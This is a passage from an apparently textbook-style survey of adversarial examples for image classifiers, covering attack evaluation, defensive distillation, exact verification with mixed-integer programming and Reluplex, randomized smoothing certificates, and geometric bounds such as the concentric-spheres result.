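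The better search also changed what the perturbations looked like. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* had described an attack that starts from a black picture and changes a few pixels at a time until the network classifies it as a chosen digit. People could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their own attack, none of the digits was recognisable, so at least some of the resemblance in the earlier pictures came from changes that weren't needed to produce the label. This suggests that a perturbation is less likely to look like its target class the closer it is to the minimum size.

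### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

An attack can also fail even though a short perturbation would change the label. This happens with the toy classifier at (−0.2, −0.2), if inputs can be negative. The ReLU's output is zero there and stays zero under any small change, so the gradient is zero and DeepFool has no direction to follow. The boundary is only 0.7 away in ℓ∞, but someone who relied on the attack might conclude that no perturbation works.

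*Defensive distillation*, a training method meant to protect networks, accidentally produced much the same effect. The trainer divides the logits by a constant T while training a first network. That network's output probabilities then serve as the training labels for a second network, whose logits are also divided by T during training. The second network is then used without the division. With T = 100, its logits are roughly 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner measured their average total size as 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At that scale, the winning probability rounds to 1 and the others to 0, and the computed gradient of the loss is often exactly zero.

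Existing attacks had succeeded on about 95% of inputs before distillation and only 0.5% after it. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits, so the rounding doesn't affect it. It succeeded every time, which shows that the 0.5% rate was due to limitations of the earlier attacks. The average perturbation length for the easiest target rose from 1.36 to 1.7, so distillation had moved the boundary a little further away.

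Rescaling a network's logits can reproduce the illusion without any training. Multiplying them all by 1,000 leaves every label, and therefore every r(x), unchanged, but can wipe out the gradient that a standard attack needs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient entries were almost all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made projected gradient descent far more effective.

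Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically, starting at 2ε. When too few recent steps have helped, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far. One uses the ordinary loss. The other divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by a gap between high-ranking scores, a ratio that stays the same when all the logits grow by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, also has full access to the network. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs on altered pictures, so vanishing gradients can't affect it.

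Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every perturbation. It has since become the standard, and RobustBench was using it to score more than 120 defences by the time *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* appeared in 2022.

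Training on perturbations that are larger than necessary can also harm a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for five extra rounds on perturbed digits. DeepFool's perturbations increased the networks' robustness by about half, while the larger ones from the fast gradient sign method reduced it. The convolutional network's error on unaltered digits fell from 1% to 0.8% with DeepFool and rose to 4.4% with the fast gradient sign method. The researchers suspect that the larger perturbations turned some digits into different ones, so the network was learning from wrong labels. As an example, they show a 1 that comes to look like a 7 as its perturbation grows.

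### Turning a network into linear constraints

An exact method has to consider every allowed perturbation at once, which is possible because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Each ReLU is either on and outputs its input, or off and outputs zero. If we knew which ReLUs were on, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation would be a routine optimisation problem.

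The difficulty is that the perturbation may switch units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handle each unit with a yes-or-no variable. Suppose that a unit's input s must lie between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, and let y be its output. They add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l(1 − a).

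If a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and the second then allows only inputs s ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = s, and the first allows only inputs s ≥ 0. The four linear conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

In the toy example, if each input can change by at most ε from (0.2, 0.2), the sum s = x_1 + x_2 lies between 0.4 − 2ε and 0.4 + 2ε. With a = 0, the output y is 0 and the score is −1, so the label can't change. With a = 1, the score is s − 1, which can reach zero only if 0.4 + 2ε ≥ 1, or ε ≥ 0.3. These are the only two cases, so the minimum ε is exactly 0.3. If ε is below 0.2, s can't become negative, so the unit must stay on and the solver can leave out the variable a.

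N units that might switch can have up to 2^N combinations of on and off. A clever solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but there is reason to doubt that any method can always be fast, because the problem is *NP-hard*. This means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for those.

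One such puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". A ReLU network can encode this puzzle. Each letter has an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and "not C" is 1 minus C's input. For a clause whose three terms are p, q and r, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which equals 1 if the terms add up to at least 1 and is smaller otherwise. The network adds up these clause values and, for each input x, subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. With m clauses, the total reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

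Now let the network answer "yes" when the total is at least m and "no" otherwise. If every input starts at 0.5, the answer is "no". An ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets the inputs go anywhere between 0 and 1, so a perturbation that changes the answer exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether a label can change is thus at least as hard as solving the puzzle. (This concerns the worst case, and trained digit classifiers may be much easier than networks built to encode puzzles.)

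### The true minima for ten digits

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed the exact smallest perturbations that change a classifier's label, to find out how good attacks were at finding them. They needed a very small network, so they trained one with three layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They picked ten test digits arbitrarily and tried to change each digit's label to each of the other nine, which gave 90 cases per norm.

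Their solver was Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) and tested on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear constraints. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output, then repairs it. If the repairs aren't enough, the solver considers the ReLU's on and off cases separately, but often it doesn't need to.

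Reluplex determines whether any input within distance d of a given digit receives the target label. Carlini and colleagues first ran the Carlini and Wagner attack to get an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, then narrowed the range by binary search. They lowered the upper bound when Reluplex found a perturbation and raised the lower bound when it proved that none existed. They stopped when the two bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

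For the ordinary network and the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished in 38 of the 90 cases. There, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minima averaged 0.038, or about ten steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The exact search improved on the attack by 11.6% on average, which is reassuring for people who rely on attacks, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In those cases the attack's gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and restarting it from random nearby points didn't help much. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the digit slightly towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it.

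They then repeated the measurements on a version of the network trained with the adversarial method of Mądry and colleagues. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished for both networks, the average minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these values are exact, the increase can't be due to a failure of the attack, as it largely was with defensive distillation. Adversarial training had moved this network's boundary away from most of the digits. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the minimum shrank, by 12.8% on average.

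The solved cases aren't a fair sample of the 90. On the ordinary network, the average distance found by the attack was 0.042 in the solved cases but 0.063 overall, so Reluplex tended to finish where the boundary was close. Adversarial training increased the distance by a factor of about 3.5, judging by the attack's upper bounds in all 90 cases. The increase is clear, but ten digits and fewer than 100 hidden units are too few to estimate its size reliably for MNIST classifiers in general.

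### Verifying a whole test set

Tjeng and colleagues worked with much larger networks, and their solver found minimal perturbations 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. Much of the gain came from identifying units that can't switch. Before solving, their program calculates the range of inputs each ReLU can receive, using a quick method first and then a slower, more precise one where it might help. In an MNIST network with 48,064 units and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, only about 312 units per digit might switch, so the solver needed only that many yes-or-no variables.

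The number of units alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Two other MNIST networks had the same 4,804 units. One had been trained to make proofs easy, and its proofs took 3.5 seconds per digit on average. The other had been trained adversarially. More than four times as many of its units could switch, and its proofs took 136 seconds per digit.

For some networks, Tjeng and colleagues tested every digit in the test set and either found a perturbation that makes the network mislabel it or proved that none exists. This gives the true robust accuracy. The table covers four versions of one network design, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different size limit. It shows the share of test digits that each version mislabels or could be made to mislabel.

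| ℓ∞ limit | No perturbation | Projected gradient descent | Exact solver | Upper bound from earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At a limit of 0.1, the attack is nearly exact. At 0.4, it misses a label-changing perturbation for almost a tenth of all digits, mostly those where the smallest such perturbation is only just within the limit. The earlier certificates underestimate robustness, leaving many robust digits unproven.

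The first row contradicts the strongest form of the claim that a small perturbation can always change the label. For 95.62% of the test digits, no attack, including any invented later, can make this network wrong by changing each pixel by up to 0.1. That limit is about 1.6 times the average change the attack used to fool Carlini and colleagues' ordinary network over all 90 cases. Each proof covers only one digit and one limit, so a change of 0.11 might still succeed, and a digit outside the test set needs its own proof.

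MNIST is also an unusually favourable case because its pixels are nearly black and white. The largest network Tjeng and colleagues verified was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the test pictures, but the network labelled only 27% of unaltered pictures correctly and was proved robust on 22.4%. The certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench does better at the same limit but is still far less accurate than an ordinary classifier.

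### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

Many certification methods avoid the yes-or-no variables by computing a set guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce under the allowed perturbations. If the correct label scores highest throughout this set, no allowed perturbation can change it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the correct label may fail to score highest only at outputs that no allowed perturbation can produce.

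The simplest version tracks a separate range for each unit without recording how the units depend on each other. If two units both output x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1, their difference is always zero, but the separate ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. On small MNIST networks without special training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best of these lower bounds on the ℓ∞ minimum was less than half the true value.

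### Certifying with random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network at all. They start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To label a picture, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, many times over, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

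R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change g's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

With two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖2, and g keeps its label as long as f gives that label to more than half of the moved cloud. The proof uses the worst f that fits the observed probabilities, which is the one that makes the cloud lose the label fastest. That f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud still has to move by σΦ⁻¹(pA) before half of it has crossed.

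Flat boundaries are thus the worst case, and the certificate is exact for them. The toy classifier has a flat boundary 0.42 from the point (0.2, 0.2). With σ = 0.25, about 95.5% of the noisy copies keep their label. Φ⁻¹(0.955) is about 1.70, so R is 0.25 × 1.70, or about 0.42, which matches the distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from σ and the two probabilities alone.

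Networks that withstand heavy noise still fail under tiny aimed changes. The certificate covers g, not f, so f may still mislabel a point very close to the original picture. If such points are rare, few of the noisy copies land on them, and they don't change g's majority vote. The noise is much larger than the aimed changes, about 97 long on an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25, but as with the noisy MNIST digits, it moves the picture by only about σ along any single direction. The certified radius is therefore a small multiple of σ.

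Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit, which gives each certificate at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying a single ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the method can't certify a radius much above 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues also had to train f on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean ones often fails on noisy ones.

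In return, the method worked on full-sized ImageNet photographs, which no other certification method could handle in 2019. Cohen and colleagues used a classifier with 67% accuracy and certified correct labels for 49% of 500 sampled test photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The certified share fell to 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. These radii are small for photographs of that size. Changing every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation about twelve times as long as the 0.5 radius. But Carlini and Wagner had changed the labels of an undefended ImageNet network with perturbations whose ℓ2 length averaged 0.32. So for about half of the sampled photographs, a perturbation long enough to fool a typical undefended network almost certainly can't change the smoothed classifier's label.

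## Two concentric spheres: how rare errors come to lie near every input

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that wrongly labelled inputs are extremely rare but still lie close to almost every picture. This is hard to check with photographs because nobody can specify which points of the cube are photographs. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues therefore invented a task in which they knew exactly where the data lie and what every label should be.

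### Errors on the spheres themselves

Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, on the surface of one of two spheres with the same centre. One sphere has radius 1 and the other has radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which one the point is on. The squares of the point's 500 coordinates add up to 1 on the smaller sphere and 1.69 on the larger.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step. The errors they found were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on the unit sphere are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

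The two spheres are the data manifold, and the errors lie on them. Each error is as likely to turn up in the data as any other point of its sphere. These errors therefore can't be explained by the popular idea that adversarial perturbations push a picture off the manifold, into regions where the network has seen no examples. Real images seem to allow errors both on and off the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold, but that a search restricted to the manifold also finds errors.

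A lack of nearby examples may still matter. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe the spheres as under-sampled, and a rough count supports this. Ten thousand points form about 50 million pairs, so the nearest of 50 million training points to a new point should also be roughly 1.25 away. The errors are far closer than that. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors. At 100 dimensions, the average distance settled near 0.7.

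### A wrong rule that almost never errs

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a simpler network that squares its hidden units. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

α_1 z_1² + α_2 z_2² + … + α_500 z_500² < 1,

so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The rule is free of errors if every α_i lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

Suppose that training sets 499 of these coefficients to 0.8 and the first one to 2. On the inner sphere the sum is then 0.8 + 1.2z_1², which exceeds 1 only if |z_1| is above about 0.41. A random point typically has a |z_1| of about 0.045, and only about one in 10²¹ has a |z_1| above 0.41, so random testing would almost certainly miss the mistake. Yet a typical point needs to move only about 0.4 to reach the mislabelled region, because it has to change just one coordinate.

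Gilmer and colleagues estimate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a rule can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴, so low that testing it on random samples would almost certainly find no errors.

### Why a cap is the best case

The bound in *Adversarial Spheres* applies to every classifier. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier mislabels. For a given μ, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a *spherical cap*, the piece that a flat cut slices off, because scattered errors would lie close to more points. Gilmer and colleagues take this result from a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.

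It remains to work out how far away the cap is. Let it consist of all points with x_1 > h, on a unit sphere in n dimensions. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry x_1² averages 1/n. In high dimensions x_1 nearly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore has measure μ when

h = −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n.

Most points have an x_1 close to zero, so they lie about h from the cap. (The written proof contains an extra factor of √2. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot omits it, and closely fits distances they measured from a million random points.)

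With n = 500 and an error rate of one in a million, −Φ⁻¹(μ) is 4.75 and the distance to the nearest error is about 0.21. The distance is 0.10 at an error rate of one in a hundred and 0.27 at one in a billion, so reducing the error rate by a factor of ten million makes the distance only about 2.6 times as large. Increasing the dimension a hundredfold at the same error rate divides the distance by ten.

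Gilmer and colleagues compared this bound with three kinds of network, including the squaring network and an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters. They trained each on five amounts of data and measured it while errors were still common enough to count. In all three, errors lay about as far from typical points as the bound permits. The network that made no errors on 20 million points fell slightly short of the bound. If its error rate were one in ten million, the bound would allow a distance of 0.23, but the attack found errors at 0.18.

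### Where the argument stops

The bound applies only if the error rate is above zero. A rule that computes a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors, so no search along the spheres can find one. The squaring network can represent this rule exactly by setting every α_i to 1/1.15², or about 0.76.

A program can also separate the spheres without being given the formula. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. This links nearly all the points on the inner sphere but leaves those on the outer sphere, which are typically 1.84 apart, isolated. With a modest amount of data, the method produces a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack. The sphere theorem therefore explains why a few errors can make a classifier fragile, but not why training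 fails to remove them.

The error-free rule also shows that the distance to the nearest error can differ from r(x), the distance to the nearest change of label. Its label changes 0.15 away from every point, outwards from the inner sphere or inwards from the outer one, which is closer than the trained network's errors. Gilmer and colleagues don't count this change of label as an error, because a point between the spheres belongs to neither class.

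Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar law could hold for handwritten digits. A sphere looks the same in all directions, whereas most of the variation among MNIST digits lies along about 100 of the 784 directions. They cut off 1% of the digits along the direction of greatest variation, and the average digit was 6.59 away from the cut-off region. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average digit was only 1.3 away from the nearest error.

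So an error rate of 1% doesn't by itself force errors to lie near most digits. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated average distance of 5.0 to the nearest error. That distance is an upper estimate, but it suggests that ordinary networks are far from the geometric limit on MNIST. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the sphere bound and concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Bounds for arbitrary classifiers on other kinds of data need further assumptions.

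### From noisy photographs to the nearest error

The distribution of photographs is unknown. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to one photograph at a time, which gives noisy copies whose distribution is known exactly.

If the boundary near the photograph is flat, the formula behind randomized smoothing gives the exact distance to the nearest error:

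d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier mislabels. Ford and colleagues used the formula to predict where an error lies instead of ruling errors out. With σ = 0.1 and 1% of copies mislabelled, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far.

For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on noisy pictures on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most pictures lay close to the line that a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network departed most from this line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

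The prediction can be quite inaccurate for a single picture. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network gave the label "miniature poodle" to 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture, so the predicted distance to an error was 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a point labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The 0.1% counted only the poodle errors, and the boundary with another class was much closer.

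Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from the noisy copies themselves to the nearest error. A theorem limits this distance without assuming a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, the median copy is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. Errors that fill a half-space reach this limit, just as errors that fill a cap nearly reach the limit on the sphere. In all five networks, the distances were close to the maximum. The sphere argument therefore carries over to real networks for noisy photographs, and moving the errors much farther away would require making fewer of them.

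The theorem doesn't cover the clean photograph at the centre of the cloud, so the evidence there comes from the measurements. One exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which became more resistant to small perturbations without improving on noisy digits. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

They suggest adding noise to pictures as a quick test of proposed defences. Several published defences that had merely hidden the gradient from attackers did not improve accuracy on noisy pictures. Eliminating errors on noisy pictures is difficult, though. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

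### Stable under noise and fragile under attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, emphasise how rarely noise changes a label. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes and attacked each picture along the gradient. For every picture whose label the attack changed, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the successful one. On ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes and tried only perturbations up to 10 times as long. The last three columns show the share of successfully attacked pictures for which at least one random perturbation also changed the label. The figures for the first three collections are medians over several pairs of classes.

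| Test pictures | Fooled by the attack | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

Their model of this behaviour has two classes of points, each filling a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2ε apart along the first axis, with ε small, so the balls overlap almost completely. The classifier labels each point by the sign of its first coordinate, x_1.

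It may seem that such a classifier should do little better than guessing. But almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the flat slice through its centre, for the same reason that x_1 is nearly always small on a sphere. Each class is therefore concentrated in a thin layer at a distance ε from the boundary. If the points fill the balls evenly, the error rate is at most

½(1 − ε²)^{n/2}.

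For ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, that is about two in a million.

In this example, moving a typical point 0.05 along the first axis changes its label. A random perturbation ten times as long typically moves the point only 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, along that axis, a tenth of what is needed. The classifier is thus accurate and stable under noise, although nearly every point has a short adversarial perturbation. The same push works on almost every other point of the class, since they lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary.

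None of this requires a steep function. The score x_1 changes by exactly as much as the point moves along the first axis, so its gradient has length 1 everywhere. Sutton and colleagues show that a classifier can be fragile without magnifying small changes, and they extend their results to moderately curved boundaries. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested earlier that networks might be fragile because their layers greatly magnify such changes.

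Their model explains how the two properties can coexist, but it assumes the short distance rather than explaining it. Moving a point by 2ε along the first axis turns it into an equally typical member of the other class, and no classifier could be more accurate on evenly filled balls. But a picture of a dog with a faint "cat" perturbation still shows a dog. So the model doesn't explain why trained networks' boundaries lie so close to pictures whose classes look very different to people.

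The results of Ford and colleagues fit with this once we compare perturbation lengths. With a flat boundary and 3,072 values, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the minimal perturbation to change 1% of labels. Sutton and colleagues tested noise only up to ten times as long. By their theorem for a flat boundary, a single random perturbation of that length has less than a one in ten million chance of success, so even one success in 2,000 tries should be very rare. On CIFAR-10, at least one try succeeded for 40.57% of the fooled pictures. A likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per picture and so overestimated the distance to the boundary, though curvature may also contribute.

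Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples to detect this kind of fragility. That is true if the noise is longer than the minimal perturbation by only a fixed factor, but the noise in randomized smoothing gets longer as the dimension grows.

The gap between the effects of random and aimed changes also depends on there being a small but fixed margin between the classes. Sutton and colleagues repeated the analysis with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Typical points in these half-balls lie only about 1/√n from the boundary. A random perturbation moves them a similar distance toward or away from it, so noise changes a constant share of labels in any dimension.

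High dimension is just as necessary. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports that random changes to prompts substantially harmed language models' performance, even though the prompts kept their meaning. An analysis found that the models' internal features varied along only four or five main directions per task, too few for random changes to average out.

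## Proofs that cover every classifier, and how real data may escape them

The bound for two concentric spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Shafahi and colleagues removed that condition by counting any differently labeled point within distance ε of an input as an adversarial example, whether or not the new label is wrong. Their theorems therefore cover even perfect classifiers, but require that no class is concentrated in a small part of the space.

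### Why half a sphere is close to nearly all of it

Suppose all inputs lie on a unit sphere in n dimensions. A classifier divides the surface into regions, one for each label. Let c be a label whose region covers at most half of the surface. This excludes at most one label. The proof has four steps.

1. The points with other labels cover at least half of the surface.
2. Now expand this set by ε, which means adding every point within ε of it. An *isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem about which shapes grow least when expanded, guarantees that the result covers at least as much as an expanded half-sphere.
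3. An expanded half-sphere covers almost everything, because most points of a high-dimensional sphere lie only about 1/√n from its equator. The uncovered share is at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).
4. Call a point of class c *safe* if the classifier labels it c and every point within ε also has the label c. All the safe points lie in the uncovered part. If class c is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread over the whole sphere, at most V times the uncovered share of its points can be there.

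A random point of class c is therefore either mislabelled already or within ε of another label with a probability of at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2).

Shafahi and colleagues measure ε along the surface. Straight-line and ℓ∞ distances are never longer than that, so the guarantee holds for them too.

If a class fills half of the sphere evenly, V is 2. With ε set to 0.1, a tenth of the length of every input, fewer than one point in a million is safe at n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. At n = 500, up to about one in ten may be safe. At n = 10, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

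As with the overlapping balls of Sutton and colleagues, a change of label need not be a mistake here. If the true classes are the two half-spheres, a perfect classifier puts its boundary on the equator, and crossing it changes the true class as well. The theorem is a problem for classifiers of photographs only because people seldom label a photograph differently after such a small change.

### The cube, and the trouble with ℓ∞

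Pictures lie in a cube, where the shape that grows least depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by starting from a Gaussian cloud, in which the slowest-growing shape is always a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. They turn each Gaussian coordinate into a number between 0 and 1 by replacing it with its rank on the bell curve. This fills the cube evenly and shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, of what it was. The expansion result therefore carries over, and the probability becomes at least

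1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where ε is now an ℓ2 length and U is the highest density of the class. U is 1 for a class that fills the whole cube evenly. (The original theorem has 2π in place of π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, correct from the proof.)

The formula does not depend on the dimension n. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. With U = 2, a perturbation of that length leaves about one point in 70,000 safe. The same length leaves the same fraction safe in a cube with a million dimensions, where two random points are typically about 408 apart.

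Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, choosing the new label in advance adds only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) to the length of the perturbation needed. For ten equal regions, the extra length is 0.86 in any dimension. For sparse attacks, the corresponding ℓ0 theorem with U = 2 guarantees that changing 136 of the 3,072 values can alter the label of 99% of correctly labelled points.

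The cube formula also holds for the ℓ∞ norm, but its guarantee there is weak. With U = 2, it guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.26, and it covers 71% of points at ε = 0.5, where the perturbation is large enough to turn any picture uniform grey.

A better proof wouldn't give a much stronger result for two equal classes. Consider a classifier whose label depends only on whether the first value in the picture exceeds 0.5. Changing the other 3,071 values has no effect on the label, so if points are spread evenly, only a share 2ε of them lies within ε of the boundary, which is about 6% when ε is 8/255. A messier version of the theorem gives almost exactly the same figure, so it has almost no room for improvement in this case. That version gives a stronger result when there are many classes. For a thousand equal regions, each filled evenly by its own class, it puts nearly a quarter of points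 within 8/255 of another label.

### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues assume that a *generator* g produces the pictures, and they assume nothing about how densely the pictures fill the cube. The generator turns a list z of d random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. It has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt.

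Any classifier of pictures also labels the lists, since each z can take the label of the picture g(z). The lists form a Gaussian cloud, so the rule about half-spaces applies directly. If no label accounts for more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures within a distance η of another label is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 0.83. Whether 2L is small depends on how long the pictures are. If we scale the pictures so that their average length matches that of the lists, about √d, and L = 1, then 2L is 20% of a typical picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

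The exact version of the bound gets stronger as the number of classes grows. At least 68% of pictures lie within L of another label when there are two equally common labels, and at least 89% when there are ten. A classifier comes closest to this limit if its boundaries are flat in the space of lists, although they may be strongly curved in the space of pictures. A classifier that divides the lists into a checkerboard of small regions leaves the pictures much closer to a boundary.

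These distances are *in-distribution*, because the generator can also produce the altered picture. Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any classifier f so that an attacker who isn't restricted to such pictures still needs a change at least half as large. The modified classifier finds the generated picture nearest to its input and returns f's label for it. The two classifiers agree on generated pictures, so accuracy doesn't drop.

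To see why the factor is two, let x be a generated picture and x′ any altered version to which the new classifier gives a different label. Let x* be the generated picture nearest to x′. Since x is a generated picture too, x* is at least as close to x′ as x is. The distance from x to x* is then at most twice the distance from x to x′. But x* is a generated picture with a different label from x, so it can't be closer to x than f's in-distribution distance. The attacker must therefore cover at least half of that distance. (The construction is simple on paper, but using it means searching the generator's whole output for every input.)

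The same geometry gives a theorem about transfer. Suppose that two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated pictures, and that each label's share plus δ is no more than half. Then for at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ

of the pictures, a single perturbation no longer than η changes both labels. If they disagree on 5% of pictures and η = 2L, that is 73%. The proof considers the pictures to which neither classifier gives the label c. They make up at least half of the total, so nearly every picture labelled c is close to one of them.

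This explains why shared perturbations should exist, but not why an attack on one network finds them. The shortest perturbation for the first network may not be a shared one, and the two networks may switch to different wrong labels. Most of the minimal perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues made for one digit network failed on another.

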